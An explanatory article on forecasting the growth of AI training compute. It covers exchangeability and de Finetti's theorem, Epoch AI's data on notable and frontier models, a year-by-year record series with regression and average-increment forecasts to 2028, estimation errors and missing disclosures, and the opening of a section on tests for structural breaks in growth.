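# Forecasting AI training compute when past periods differ

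## What a forecast from past years assumes

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. People often confuse FLOP with FLOP per second, which measures speed. A chip that runs at $10^{15}$ FLOP per second for $10^7$ seconds (about 116 days) performs $10^{22}$ FLOP, and ten thousand such chips perform $10^{26}$. Real training runs perform fewer because chips spend part of their time waiting for data.

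"Compute" alone is a broader term than "training compute". In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) use it for the processing power and hardware needed to develop and run AI systems. They explain that people forecast compute because one group of methods uses trends in processing power, hardware investment and training computation to estimate when very capable AI will arrive. Sarma and colleagues think compute trends have predictive value because these trends follow from hardware economics, but they add that the field lacks resolved forecasts to calibrate against.

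Most forecasts of training compute take a growth rate from past years and extend it. This only makes sense if the past years resemble the coming ones in the relevant ways. For example, the record series is the largest published training-compute estimate at the end of each year from 2012 to 2025. It has 14 values, and so 13 year-to-year changes. Someone forecasting the record for 2030 can use those 13 changes and whatever she knows about why they happened.

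### Growth on a logarithmic scale

If compute multiplies by the same factor $g$ every year, it grows exponentially: after $t$ years a starting value $C_0$ has become $C_0 g^t$. Base-10 logarithms turn that curve into a straight line:

$$\log_{10} C_t = \log_{10} C_0 + b\,t, \qquad b = \log_{10} g.$$

The slope $b$ is the growth rate in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) per year, so the doubling time is $\log_{10} 2 / b \approx 0.301/b$ years.

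| Growth per year | Orders of magnitude per year | Doubling time | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.41x | 0.15 | 24 months | about 6x |
| 2x | 0.30 | 12 months | 32x |
| 3x | 0.48 | 7.6 months | 243x |
| 4x | 0.60 | 6.0 months | 1,024x |
| 5x | 0.70 | 5.2 months | 3,125x |
| 10x | 1.00 | 3.6 months | 100,000x |

Doubling times of 6.0 and 5.2 months sound nearly the same, but after five years they are a factor of three apart.

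The yearly increment is the change in $\log_{10}$ of the record from one year-end to the next. Averaging increments preserves the total growth. Suppose the record grows by 0.2 orders of magnitude one year and by 1.0 the next. The average increment is 0.6, or 4x a year, and two years at that rate give the correct total of about 16x. Averaging the growth factors (1.6x and 10x) instead gives 5.8x a year, which would make the total 34x.

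### Exchangeable years

A forecaster who averages the 13 increments and ignores their dates is treating them as exchangeable, which means that their joint probability stays the same in any order. Caprio (2025), in *Towards cardinal uncertainty quantification in AI*, gives the example of measuring the heights of children from a homogeneous group, where the order of measurement carries no information.

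Observations can be exchangeable even if they differ. The blog post *Understanding exchangeability in statistical modeling* (2022) recounts an old objection by the statistician Kempthorne, that schools plainly differ from one another, and replies that he wrongly took "exchangeable" to mean "identical". Similarly, a forecaster can treat years as exchangeable while being sure that compute will grow much faster in some than in others, as long as they have no idea beforehand which ones.

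The levels of the record series cannot be treated as exchangeable. A record never falls unless someone revises an old estimate, so most reorderings of the 14 values give a history that could not have happened. If 14 different values were exchangeable, the chance of their coming out in rising order would be 1 in 14!, or about 1 in 87 billion. Any assumption of exchangeability must therefore apply to a series with the growth removed, either the yearly increments or the deviations of the record from a straight trend line.

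A forecaster cannot assume both that deviations from the trend line are exchangeable and that yearly increments are. If the deviations are exchangeable, a year far above the line produces a large increment on the way up and, usually, a small one on the way back. The correlation between neighbouring increments is then exactly −0.5, while increments further apart are uncorrelated. Exchangeable increments would need the same correlation for every pair. The choice also changes the forecast. Suppose the yearly scatter is 0.3 orders of magnitude under either assumption and the growth rate is known. If the increments are exchangeable and scatter independently around that rate, their errors accumulate, and the typical error after four years is $0.3 \times \sqrt{4} = 0.6$ orders of magnitude, a factor of 4 either way. If the deviations scatter independently around the line instead, the typical error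 is still 0.3, a factor of 2.

Increments seem the safer choice for training compute, since no obvious force would pull the record back to a trend line drawn in 2012. They are still an imperfect fit, because shuffling them removes the dependence between neighbouring years. After one huge training run sets a record that is hard to beat, the next year may well bring no new record.

### Learning from one year about another

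Independence is a stronger assumption than exchangeability, and it is usually the wrong one for a forecaster. If years are independent with known probabilities, what happened in past years doesn't change the probability for the next. Fortini and Petrone (2024) write in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* that assuming independence amounts to "no learning".

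A simple example shows how treating years as exchangeable differs from treating them as independent. In this example, a year is fast if the record grows by more than half an order of magnitude. A forecaster thinks the long-run share of fast years is equally likely to be 80% or 40%, so her probability that next year is fast is 60%. After three fast years in a row, Bayes' rule gives odds of 8 to 1 in favour of the 80% share, and her probability of another fast year rises to 76%. She treats the years as exchangeable, because the same results in any other order would have led her to the same forecast. A colleague who treats years as independent, each with a 60% chance of being fast, stays at 60% however many fast years he sees.

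Before seeing any data, the colleague gives five fast years in a row a probability of 8%, and she gives it 17%. Her uncertainty about the growth rate applies to all five years at once, so it does not average out. A five-year forecast that assumes the years are independent and the rate is known therefore tends to be too narrow.

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that this toy case is the general one. If a sequence of observations $X_1, X_2, \dots$ is exchangeable and could go on for ever, its probabilities must have the form

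$$\Pr(X_1 \le x_1,\ X_2 \le x_2,\ \dots,\ X_n \le x_n) = \int F(x_1)\,F(x_2)\cdots F(x_n)\;\pi(dF).$$

Here each $X_i$ is a yearly increment and each $x_i$ is a threshold for that increment. $F$ is a candidate distribution for the increments, with $F(x)$ the probability of an increment of at most $x$, and $\pi$ is the forecaster's probability distribution over the candidates. It is as if somebody picked one distribution at random according to $\pi$, kept it hidden, and drew each year's increment independently from it. In the toy case, $\pi$ puts half its weight on "80% fast" and half on "40% fast". In practical terms, putting a prior on the unknown distribution of independent data is logically equivalent to assuming that the data are exchangeable (*More Uses of Exchangeability*, 2009).

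### Thirteen years are not an infinite sequence

The theorem requires a sequence that can be extended indefinitely. It can fail for a fixed, short sequence, even one with only two observations. Gavalakis and Kontoyiannis (2022), in *Information-Theoretic de Finetti*, give an example of two variables that always differ, taking the values (1,0) or (0,1) with probability one half each. Swapping the variables leaves these probabilities unchanged, so they are exchangeable. But no hidden coin could have produced them, because any coin, whatever its bias, has some chance of landing the same way twice.

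The gap between exchangeability and independent draws can be very large. Vovk (2025), in *Exchangeability and randomness for infinite and finite sequences*, considers the event that $N$ observations are the numbers 1 to $N$ in some order. Dealing out a shuffled pack of cards numbered 1 to $N$ gives an exchangeable sequence in which this event is certain. With independent draws from one distribution, its probability is at most $N!/N^N$, which is 0.6% for $N = 7$ and about 1 in 49,000 for the 13 increments of the record series.

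In *Finite Exchangeable Sequences* (1980), Diaconis and Freedman proved that the distribution of the first $k$ of $n$ exchangeable observations lies within a distance of $k(k-1)/n$ of some mixture of the kind in de Finetti's formula, when the observations can take infinitely many values. For $k = 13$, this bound is $156/n$. Bringing it down to 0.1 would require the 13 years to be the first of 1,560 exchangeable years, which is implausible for AI hardware.

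This matters less than it sounds, because the bound covers the worst case and Vovk notes that, for prediction, the difference shows up only in data that would look odd under independent sampling. The models that forecasters fit, such as a bell curve with an unknown mean, are already mixtures of the de Finetti kind. But the forecaster cannot say that her model follows from a judgement of symmetry alone, because she has made an extra assumption.

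Exchangeability alone supports a modest forecast. If the next increment is exchangeable with the past 13, it is equally likely to take any rank among the 14, so it falls between the smallest and largest past increments with probability at least 12/14, or 86%. Conformal prediction, which builds prediction ranges from such ranks, can do slightly better by choosing the range more carefully. But Vovk points out that it can exclude nothing at error rates below $1/N$, here 1/14, so no informative range can have a guaranteed probability above 13/14, or 93%. A 95% range from 13 increments therefore also requires an assumption about the shape of the distribution.

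### Two kinds of year

Full exchangeability is a strong assumption for years in which the money, the chips and the models all changed. De Finetti saw the general problem in 1938 and proposed a weaker condition, partial exchangeability, which Fortini and Petrone explain with his example of two coins. If the coins look exactly alike, all the tosses are exchangeable. If the coins are completely different, the tosses form two separate sequences, and one doesn't help predict the other. If they look almost alike, the tosses of one coin still affect the forecast for the other, but less directly. Observations are partially exchangeable when a forecaster would allow shuffling within each kind but not across kinds.

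Suppose a laboratory could pay for the record training run out of its research budget in some years and had to raise outside money in others. Reordering the years within either group doesn't change the forecaster's probabilities, but swapping years between the groups does. De Finetti's formula then has two hidden distributions instead of one, and $\pi$ becomes a joint belief about the pair. *Partial Exchangeability for Contingency Tables* (Diaconis, 2022) describes the same structure for men and women with a yes-or-no outcome. There the belief is a distribution over a square, with the long-run share of yes outcomes among men along one side and the share among women along the other. Under full exchangeability, all the belief lies on the diagonal, where the two shares are equal.

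With the same toy numbers, each kind of year has a long-run share of fast years of either 80% or 40%, and the forecaster thinks there is a three-in-four chance that both kinds have the same share. After she sees three fast research-budget years, her probability that another such year is fast rises to 76%, as before, and her probability that an outside-money year is fast rises from 60% to 68%. The outside-money probability would also have risen to 76% if she had been certain that the two kinds have the same share, and it would have stayed at 60% if she had thought them unrelated. *Separate Exchangeability as Modeling Principle in Bayesian Nonparametrics* (Rebaudo, Lin and Müller, 2021) treats both of those assumptions as degenerate extremes, because pooling everything ignores known differences and separating everything ignores known similarities.

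### Past similarity and future membership

A forecast from past years assumes that the coming years will resemble them. This assumption is often merged with the claim that past years resemble one another, which anyone can check, if only weakly, against the 13 existing numbers. Whether 2027 will resemble those years can't be checked yet, because its number doesn't exist.

Neither claim implies the other. Two forecasters could agree that the 13 past increments are exchangeable, and agree on every probability concerning them, but still disagree about the next five years. One thinks the new increments will be further draws from the same hidden distribution, while the other thinks an electricity shortage is about to halve growth. Data from 2012 to 2025 can't be evidence for one view over the other, because both forecasters gave the same probability to everything that happened. Similarly, in Caprio's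 example of children's heights, the prediction range for the next height holds if the next person comes from the same group, but not if that person is an adult.

It is just as possible that past years fall into two clearly different periods and that the coming years will belong with the later one. In that case, a forecaster who finds that growth changed can still forecast by relying on the later years.

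Statisticians have long known that the hard part of inference is justifying the step from past cases to a new one. Lindley and Novick (1981), in *The Role of Exchangeability in Inference*, describe inference as passing from a sample to a new individual, with exchangeability as one way to justify the step. Rebaudo and colleagues trace the problem to Hume's problem of induction and argue that no such prediction is justified without some subjective judgement of homogeneity, which de Finetti called "analogy".

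If growth kept the same pace through several changes in who paid for training and which chips they bought, that is a reason to expect the same pace after the next change. But the evidence is then counted in periods rather than years, and there may be only three or four periods in the 13 years of data. De Finetti also addressed this situation, writing that when the coming case is of a new type, all the information about it is indirect.

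The judgement also depends on what the forecaster knows, not only on what the world is like. Fortini and Petrone stress that, for de Finetti, exchangeability expresses a person's information and is not a physical property of the sequence. A forecaster who learns that a company has ordered the chips for a particular run in 2027 can no longer treat 2027 as interchangeable with other years, even if the growth process has not changed.

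### Three ways to be unsure

Even if the model is right, a growth rate estimated from only a few years of data has sampling error. If annual increments vary independently around a fixed rate with a standard deviation of 0.3 orders of magnitude, the average of 13 of them is typically off by about $0.3/\sqrt{13} = 0.08$ orders of magnitude a year. Over a five-year forecast, that error grows to 0.42 orders of magnitude, a factor of 2.6. More years of past data would reduce it.

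Model uncertainty is uncertainty about the assumptions behind a forecast, such as whether increments or deviations are exchangeable, whether there is one kind of year or two, and which kind comes next. The usual error margin around a trend leaves this out because it is calculated as if one model were correct. A forecaster who can assign weights to the alternative models can average their forecasts. If one model gives a 20% chance that the record passes some threshold by 2030 and another gives 70%, the average with equal weights is 45%.

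But she may have no grounds for equal weights, or for any others. Then she cannot defend the 45%, and can say only that the probability lies somewhere from 20% to 70%. De Cooman, De Bock and Diniz (2015) develop a theory for this situation in *Coherent Predictive Inference under Exchangeability with Imprecise Probabilities*. They observe that de Finetti's theorem leaves infinitely many candidates for $\pi$. They accept that a forecaster with a range can be undecided. For example, if a power company should build a new line whenever the chance exceeds 40%, it should build under one model but not under the other. A follower of de Finetti would object that a person's probabilities are her own affair and need only be consistent with one another, so she should name one. De Cooman and colleagues think indecision is natural for someone who has learned little about the problem.

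### One trend, or a set of models

Forecasters commonly use a pooled trend, which means they fit one growth rate to all the past years together, extend the line, and draw a margin around it. This treats the increments (or the deviations) of all the past years as exchangeable with one another and with those of every forecast year. It gives the smallest sampling error possible with the data and a single probability for any event of interest. But the margin is calculated from the scatter of past years, so it gives no sign if the coming years are of a different kind.

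The other approach keeps a set of probability models, which statisticians call a credal set. It contains every model the forecaster is unwilling to rule out, and the models can differ over which past years the coming ones will resemble. For any event, she reports the lowest and highest probabilities that the models give, called the lower and upper probability. The pooled trend can be one of the models, and its probability then always lies within these bounds. The usefulness of the bounds depends on which models she includes. A single far-fetched model can widen them until they exclude almost nothing, while leaving out an awkward but reasonable one brings back the false confidence she was trying to avoid.

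## Choose the data and fit one trend to all years

To fit one trend to all years, a forecaster needs a list of training runs with a date and a compute estimate for each. The usual source is Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that publishes a database of more than 3,000 AI models. The fitted growth rate ranges from about 4x to nearly 10x a year, depending on which of these models the forecaster includes.

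### Which models to count

In May 2024, Epoch AI fitted trends to several groups of models. It called a model notable if it had more than 1,000 citations, a state-of-the-art result, historical importance or many users. It called a model frontier if its training run was among the ten largest when the model was released. It also fitted a separate trend to notable language models released since June 2017, when Google researchers introduced the Transformer, the network design that modern language models use. Epoch AI later fitted a line to 428 notable models published up to September 2025. Its dashboard *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November 2026, gives a growth rate for the five largest language models, and its September 2026 summary gives an interval for that rate.

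| Models | Period | Growth per year | 90% interval | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notable | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1x | 3.7x to 4.6x | about 1,200x |
| Notable (428 models) | 2010 to Sept 2025 | 4.7x | 4.3x to 5.2x | about 2,300x |
| Frontier language (top 5) | since 2020 | 5x | 4x to 6x | about 3,100x |
| Frontier (top 10) | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3x | 4.9x to 5.7x | about 4,200x |
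| Notable language | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5x | 7.4x to 12.2x | about 77,000x |

The analysis of 428 models gives annual growth as 4.4x in its headline and 4.7x in its results table. The difference is minor, since 4.4x lies inside the interval for 4.7x, but over five years it compounds to a factor of 1.4.

Sampling noise doesn't explain the larger gaps. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026), which fits the same kind of trend to AI chips, points out that a forecaster can reject equal growth rates if their confidence intervals don't overlap, and that this test is conservative. The May 2024 intervals for notable and frontier models don't overlap. The two trends cover different sets of models. The notable list includes many small academic models, and its 2023 entries span nine orders of magnitude, from $4.9\times10^{16}$ FLOP for PeptideBERT, a biology model,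 to $5.0\times10^{25}$ FLOP for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra.

The 9.5x growth rate for language models mostly reflects their catching up with the frontier, the largest training runs of any kind. In June 2017 the original Transformer used $7.4\times10^{18}$ FLOP, about 900 times less than the largest run. Language models could grow faster than the frontier until they reached it, which Epoch dates to around 2020. After that, Epoch's estimate for the largest language models drops to 5.0x. Extending the 9.5x rate to 2030 assumes that catch-up growth can continue even though language models have already reached the frontier.

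The trend depends much more on the type of rule used to define "frontier" models than on the number of models included. Epoch tried every cut-off from the top 5 to the top 20 and got between 5.15x and 5.44x. An older definition, which compared each model with the average of its two-year window, gives only 3.7x on the same data.

A forecaster can also compare yearly medians instead of fitting a line. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) uses the training compute of each year's median notable model, which grew 48-fold from 2023 to 2024 and 1.35-fold from 2024 to 2025. The largest published run, by contrast, did not grow in 2024 and grew tenfold in 2025. The paper treats the 48-fold growth as exceptional and uses the 1.35-fold growth in its comparison with other sources, so its growth rate is based on a single year's change.

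The database's entry criteria have also changed. Under Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, which sets out the current criteria, a model needs more than 5,000 citations to count as notable on citations alone, up from 1,000. A model can now also qualify if its training cost more than $1 million or 1% of the cost of the most expensive run to date, whichever is greater. This cost rule selects models by something very close to training compute, the quantity being forecast, and its threshold can rise as the most expensive run costs more. The rule may account for part of the rise from 4.1x to 4.7x. Coverage is also uneven. Epoch describes it as most thorough for language and vision models since 2018 and only fair for the eight years before.

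The right group of models depends on the question. Forecasting how many models will cross a regulatory threshold requires the broad list, and even that may be too short. Epoch AI warns that for thresholds far below the frontier, the true number of published models could easily be four times its projection. Forecasting the largest training run in 2028 requires only the top of the list.

### Building the record series

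Epoch's table of 428 models gives these values for the record series.

| Year-end | Record model | Type | FLOP | $\log_{10}$ | Increment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Unsupervised High-level Feature Learner | vision | $6.0\times10^{17}$ | 17.78 | |
| 2013 | DistBelief NNLM | language | $2.6\times10^{18}$ | 18.41 | 0.64 |
| 2014 | SNM-skip | language | $3.0\times10^{20}$ | 20.48 | 2.06 |
| 2015 | AlphaGo Fan | games | $3.8\times10^{20}$ | 20.58 | 0.10 |
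| 2016 | GNMT | language | $6.6\times10^{21}$ | 21.82 | 1.24 |
| 2017 | no new record | | $6.6\times10^{21}$ | 21.82 | 0.00 |
| 2018 | ResNeXt-101 32x48d | vision | $8.7\times10^{21}$ | 21.94 | 0.12 |
| 2019 | AlphaStar | games | $1.1\times10^{23}$ | 23.04 | 1.10 |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | language | $3.1\times10^{23}$ | 23.49 | 0.45 |
| 2021 | FLAN 137B | language | $2.0\times10^{24}$ | 24.30 | 0.81 |
| 2022 | Minerva | language | $2.7\times10^{24}$ | 24.43 | 0.13 |
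| 2023 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | multimodal | $5.0\times10^{25}$ | 25.70 | 1.27 |
| 2024 | no new record | | $5.0\times10^{25}$ | 25.70 | 0.00 |
| 2025 | Grok 4 | multimodal | $5.0\times10^{26}$ | 26.70 | 1.00 |

Sorting Epoch's table by publication date and keeping the largest figure so far reproduces all 14 values in the series. The table stops in September 2025, so it would miss a larger run from the last months of that year, but Epoch's September 2026 summary still lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known run. Epoch dropped two versions of the Go program AlphaGo as outliers in 2024, but they don't affect this series because the table now puts both below $10^{21}$ FLOP.

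Removing a single entry can change the yearly increments substantially. Without FLAN 137B, the 2021 record would be $1.0\times10^{24}$, from Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 Titan. That would lower the 2021 increment from 0.81 to 0.51 and raise the next one from 0.13 to 0.43. Without SNM-skip, the 2014 record would be less than a fifth as large, and that year's large jump would be spread over two years.

### A line through the records

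Ordinary least squares picks the straight line that makes the squared vertical distances to the points as small as possible. Let $y_i$ be the base-10 logarithm of the record at the end of year $t_i$, with bars for averages. The slope is

$$\hat b = \frac{\sum (t_i-\bar t)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sum (t_i-\bar t)^2} = \frac{144.3}{227.5} = 0.634.$$

The fitted slope is equivalent to growth of 4.3x a year, or a doubling every 5.7 months. The records scatter around the line with a standard deviation of $s = 0.48$ orders of magnitude, so the standard error of the slope is $0.48/\sqrt{227.5} = 0.032$. With 14 points and two fitted numbers, a 90% interval extends 1.78 standard errors either side of the slope, from 0.578 to 0.691, or 3.8x to 4.9x a year.

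The line accounts for 97% of the variance in the logarithms ($R^2 = 0.97$). This close fit is not strong evidence for steady growth, because a record can only rise, and almost any series that climbs nine orders of magnitude without falling will lie close to some straight line.

Extended to the end of 2028, the line reaches $4.1\times10^{28}$ FLOP. The 90% prediction interval, which is meant to contain the record itself and not just the line, is

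$$\hat y_{2028} \pm 1.78\,s\,\sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{14} + \frac{(2028-\bar t)^2}{227.5}} = 28.61 \pm 1.03.$$

In FLOP, it runs from $3.8\times10^{27}$ to $4.4\times10^{29}$, a factor of 11 either way.

The terms under the root explain why this interval is so much wider than the one for the growth rate. The last two, 0.07 and 0.40, come from uncertainty about where the line is, which more past data would reduce. The 1 accounts for the scatter of individual years around the line, which will affect the 2028 record however much past data we have. Compounding the 3.8x to 4.9x range for three years would give an interval of only a factor of 1.5 either way.

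### The average increment

A simpler method averages the 13 yearly increments. The mean is 0.686 orders of magnitude, or 4.85x a year, and the standard deviation is 0.63 orders of magnitude. Three more years at the mean rate would take the record from $5.0\times10^{26}$ at the end of 2025 to about $5.7\times10^{28}$ at the end of 2028.

The records between the first and last cancel out when the increments are added, so the average increment is the total rise divided by 13 and depends only on the 2012 and 2025 values. The regression uses all 14 values, and its slope is lower because the 2014 and 2016 records lie well above a line from the first point to the last. The regression is also less sensitive to the newest estimate. If Grok 4 used only a third of the compute that Epoch estimates, xAI's earlier model Grok 3 would hold the 2025 record at $3.5\times10^{26}$ FLOP. The 2028 forecast would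 then fall by a factor of 1.55 with the average increment and 1.13 with the regression.

The intervals differ far more than the central forecasts. If increments vary independently around a fixed mean, the standard error of that mean is $0.63/\sqrt{13} = 0.175$, more than five times the standard error of the regression slope. The 90% interval for the growth rate becomes 2.4x to 10x a year. For the 2028 record, three new increments add their own variation on top of this:

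$$28.76 \pm 1.78 \times 0.63 \times \sqrt{3 + \tfrac{9}{13}} = 28.76 \pm 2.16.$$

This range runs from $3.9\times10^{26}$ to $8.4\times10^{30}$ FLOP. The lower end is below the existing record, which is impossible unless Epoch lowers its estimate of Grok 4's training compute. The error comes from the bell curve, which gives each year a 14% chance of a negative increment. Drawing three increments at random from the 13 past ones, with repeats allowed, avoids this but still gives a very wide 90% range, from $1.1\times10^{27}$ to $4.3\times10^{30}$ FLOP.

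The same 14 numbers give a range of about a hundredfold if yearly surprises fade, or several thousandfold if they accumulate. The data fit fading somewhat better. The correlation between neighbouring increments is −0.53, close to the −0.5 expected if deviations from a trend line are independent, and the deviations themselves show almost no correlation from one year to the next (0.03). Since 2012, the record's growth over three-year stretches has ranged from 17-fold to 2,500-fold, which is much less variation than three increments drawn at random would produce.

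But with 13 increments, a correlation of −0.53 is less than two standard errors from zero. Part of it would also arise even if nothing pulled the underlying growth back to a line, because a giant run is hard to beat the year after, and because overestimating one record makes the increment into that year too large and the next one too small. For a forecast a few years ahead, the regression interval is probably too narrow and the accumulating one too wide.

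### 428 models are not 428 years

Epoch's regression on notable models has 30 times as many points as the record series, and its 90% interval is narrow, at 4.3x to 5.2x. But the formula for that interval assumes that each model's distance from the trend is independent of the others'.

Models from the same year are built with similar chips, budgets and ideas about what is worth training, and some include the same training run. When a developer builds on an existing model, Epoch counts the base model's compute as part of the new model's. Its table therefore lists Google's PaLM, U-PaLM and Flan-PaLM at $2.5\times10^{24}$ FLOP each and Minerva at $2.7\times10^{24}$, although all four include the same large run. Three models in NVIDIA's NVLM family, published on the same day, each appear at $3.0\times10^{24}$.

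Suppose each model's distance from the trend has two parts, a shock common to its year with standard deviation $\sigma_u$ and an individual part with standard deviation $\sigma_e$. With $m$ models in every year, the variance of the slope is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat b) = \frac{\sigma_u^2 + \sigma_e^2/m}{\sum (t-\bar t)^2},$$

where the sum runs over calendar years. Adding models shrinks only the individual part. Epoch's interval implies a standard error of about 0.025 orders of magnitude a year. If it found ten times as many models, the usual formula would cut this to 0.008. But with 16 calendar years and a common shock of 0.3 orders of magnitude, the true standard error can't fall below 0.016 however many models anyone finds. If shocks carry over from year to year, the limit is higher still.

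The extra models help describe the typical model of a given year. But a forecast for 2028 depends on how much one year can differ from the next, and the extra models provide much less information about that.

### Errors in the estimates

Developers often don't disclose their training compute, so researchers have to estimate it. Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes two main methods. One counts operations from the model's design, which for a typical language model gives roughly 6 × parameters × training examples × passes over the data. The other multiplies chip-time by the chip's peak speed and by the share of that speed the run achieved. For example, OpenAI reported about 2,500 days of chip-time for its image model ImageGPT. At a peak speed of $1.25\times10^{14}$ FLOP per second and Epoch's assumed utilisation of 30%, that makes $8.1\times10^{21}$ FLOP.

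Epoch grades its estimates by 90% error bounds, with a factor of 3 either way for "confident", 10 for "likely" and 31 for "speculative". A factor of 3 corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.29 orders of magnitude. Even if every record in the series were graded "confident" and the errors were independent, those errors would account for over a third of the variance in the yearly increments, so some of the apparent unevenness in growth may be estimation error.

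When developers reveal too little for either method, Epoch AI can infer compute from benchmark scores. It tested this on models with known compute and reports that the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0. The same list of large models puts OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at $6.4\times10^{25}$ FLOP, whereas the 428-model table has $2.1\times10^{26}$, over three times as much. Grok 3 also differs, at $4.6\times10^{26}$ in the list and $3.5\times10^{26}$ in the table.

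The newest record matters most and is among the least certain. Epoch AI says it based its Grok 4 estimate largely on xAI's public statements, which it describes as often vague. Taking the largest of many uncertain estimates also biases the record upward, because an estimate that is too high is more likely to become the record. If disclosure gets worse over time, this bias increases and makes compute appear to have grown slightly faster than it did.

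Estimates change after publication. Poleg's *Frontier training compute* plots a monthly running maximum from Epoch's database and warns that recent values can be revised. Epoch AI's *Changelog* covers changes to the format and documentation, but not to individual estimates. Anyone who wants to reproduce a forecast later should therefore save a dated copy of the data.

### The missing record of 2026

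Epoch lists 33 models above $10^{25}$ FLOP but gives no numerical compute estimate for eight of them, including OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Epoch did not infer their training compute from benchmark scores because reasoning models also use extra compute when they answer questions, and because newer models score higher with the same amount of training.

By 2026, the gap in published estimates extended to the largest training runs. No published estimate in Epoch's September 2026 summary exceeds Grok 4's, from July 2025. The closest thing to a disclosure is secondhand. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a December post on the forum LessWrong, relays a statement by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, that most models it released in 2026 used at most $10^{26}$ FLOP, a fifth of Grok 4's figure. A reply points out that, because the statement covers only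 "most" models, Anthropic's largest, Mythos and Fable, could have used more.

A forecaster could enter 2026 as a year without growth. The mean increment would then fall from 0.686 to 0.637, and the 2028 forecast would fall from $5.7\times10^{28}$ to $9.4\times10^{27}$ FLOP, because it would add one less year of growth to the same starting point. The regression forecast would fall less, from $4.1\times10^{28}$ to $2.6\times10^{28}$ FLOP. Before accepting the sixfold cut, she should consider that the series would look the same if a company had trained a larger model without disclosing its compute. It is safer to treat the 2026 record as unknown but at least $5.0\times10^{26}$ FLOP. The zero increment for 2024 is also somewhat doubtful, since o1 dates from that year.

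A trend fitted to published estimates predicts the largest estimate that will be public at the end of 2028. The largest training run carried out by then could use much more compute.

### Whether reinforcement learning counts

Developers first train a language model to predict text (pre-training) and then adjust it in post-training. One part of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and the training process rewards the good ones. Reinforcement learning used to take little compute, but that has changed. Palazzolo reports in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* that xAI said it spent ten times as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok 3.

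Epoch's main compute figure covers pre-training, including that of any base model, and its documentation puts fine-tuning in a separate column. DataHub, which hosts a copy of the data, also lists post-training compute separately, but the Anthropic statement includes post-training. A forecaster who mixes the two kinds of figures will see a jump in growth that comes only from the change in what is counted.

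So far the choice has little effect on the record series. Even if she dropped Grok 4 and used Grok 3 as the 2025 record, average growth would be 4.7x a year instead of 4.85x. The choice could matter much more by 2028 if developers shift a large share of their chips to reinforcement learning.

Counting FLOP also understates that shift, because chips work less efficiently during reinforcement learning. Epoch AI assumes they reach 5% to 20% of peak speed, compared with 15% to 35% in pre-training. At the midpoints of those ranges, a company that split its chip-time equally between the two would get only a third of its FLOP from reinforcement learning.

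Both conventions exclude experiments and abandoned runs. Epoch AI uses "training compute" to mean compute for the final run only, and by that definition OpenAI's GPT-5 used less than the earlier GPT-4.5. Epoch thinks the total compute for developing GPT-5 was probably higher, because OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. The record for training compute can therefore stay the same while a company's total compute use grows.

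### The case for pooling

The data are sparse and noisy, which is a good argument for fitting all the years together. A trend line's slope becomes much more precise as the line gets longer. Given the same scatter, a line through only the last seven records would have a slope error nearly three times as large as a line through all 14. Averages over short periods are even less precise. The mean of four increments has a standard error of 0.32 orders of magnitude, so its growth rate is typically off by a factor of two, and two such periods can look very different even if nothing changed between them. A forecaster who gives each period its own growth rate is then overfitting, or fitting noise.

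Pooling all the years also removes the choice of start date, which is easy to abuse. Average growth up to 2025 is 3.5x a year if the series starts at the end of 2016 and 5.7x if it starts at the end of 2022. By 2028, forecasts based on those two rates differ by more than a factor of four, and someone who wants a high or low number can find a respectable reason for either date. Using every available year doesn't make the forecast right, but it prevents the forecaster from picking the years after seeing the result. Epoch similarly recommends its own pooled figure, 4x to 5x a year, as a baseline to use before considering bottlenecks or reasons for a speed-up.

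A trend fitted to all years still depends on which models are chosen. In *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, Sharma (2026) fits one line to twelve "representative" frontier models from 2012 to 2026 and gets 3.5x a year. He extends this from $3\times10^{26}$ FLOP in 2026 to about $10^{31.4}$ in 2035, as a conditional scenario, not a prediction. He calls the slope fragile because one low point, Google's 2018 language model BERT-Large, pulls it down. Leaving it out would move the rate towards the 4.2x that he takes from earlier research. In Epoch's table, more than ten earlier models had used more compute than BERT-Large, so it was not a frontier model under the top-10 rule. By comparison, dropping any single year from the record series moves its regression slope at most from 4.3x to 4.05x.

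The slope is fragile, and any error in it compounds over nine years. From the same starting point, Epoch's 5x a year would lead to a training run in 2035 that is 24 times as large as the one this slope gives.

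## Test whether growth changed between periods

A trend fitted to all years assumes that growth kept one pace. A forecaster can test part of that assumption by looking for a structural break, a date at which the level or growth rate of a series changes. Epoch AI found no reliable break among notable models as a whole, but a clear one among frontier models around 2018. In the record series, the test result depends on how the forecaster treats yearly surprises, and it depends too much on a single model from 2014.

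### How a break test works

The test fits three kinds of trend to the same data. With $y_t$ the base-10 logarithm of compute at time $t$ and $\tau$ the date of the break, they are

$$\text{one line:}\quad y_t = a + b\,t$$

$$\text{kink:}\quad y_t = a + b\,t + c\,\max(0,\ t-\tau)$$

$$\text{jump:}\quad y_t = a_1 + b_1 t \ \text{ up to } \tau, \qquad y_t = a_2 + b_2 t \ \text{ after } \tau.$$

In the kink model, the slope changes at $\tau$ but the two lines meet there. In the jump model, the second line can also start higher or lower than the first one ended. If compute fell below its trend once and then grew as fast as before, the jump model can fit this correctly. The kink model can only fit it as slower growth, so extending the kinked line gives forecasts that are too low.

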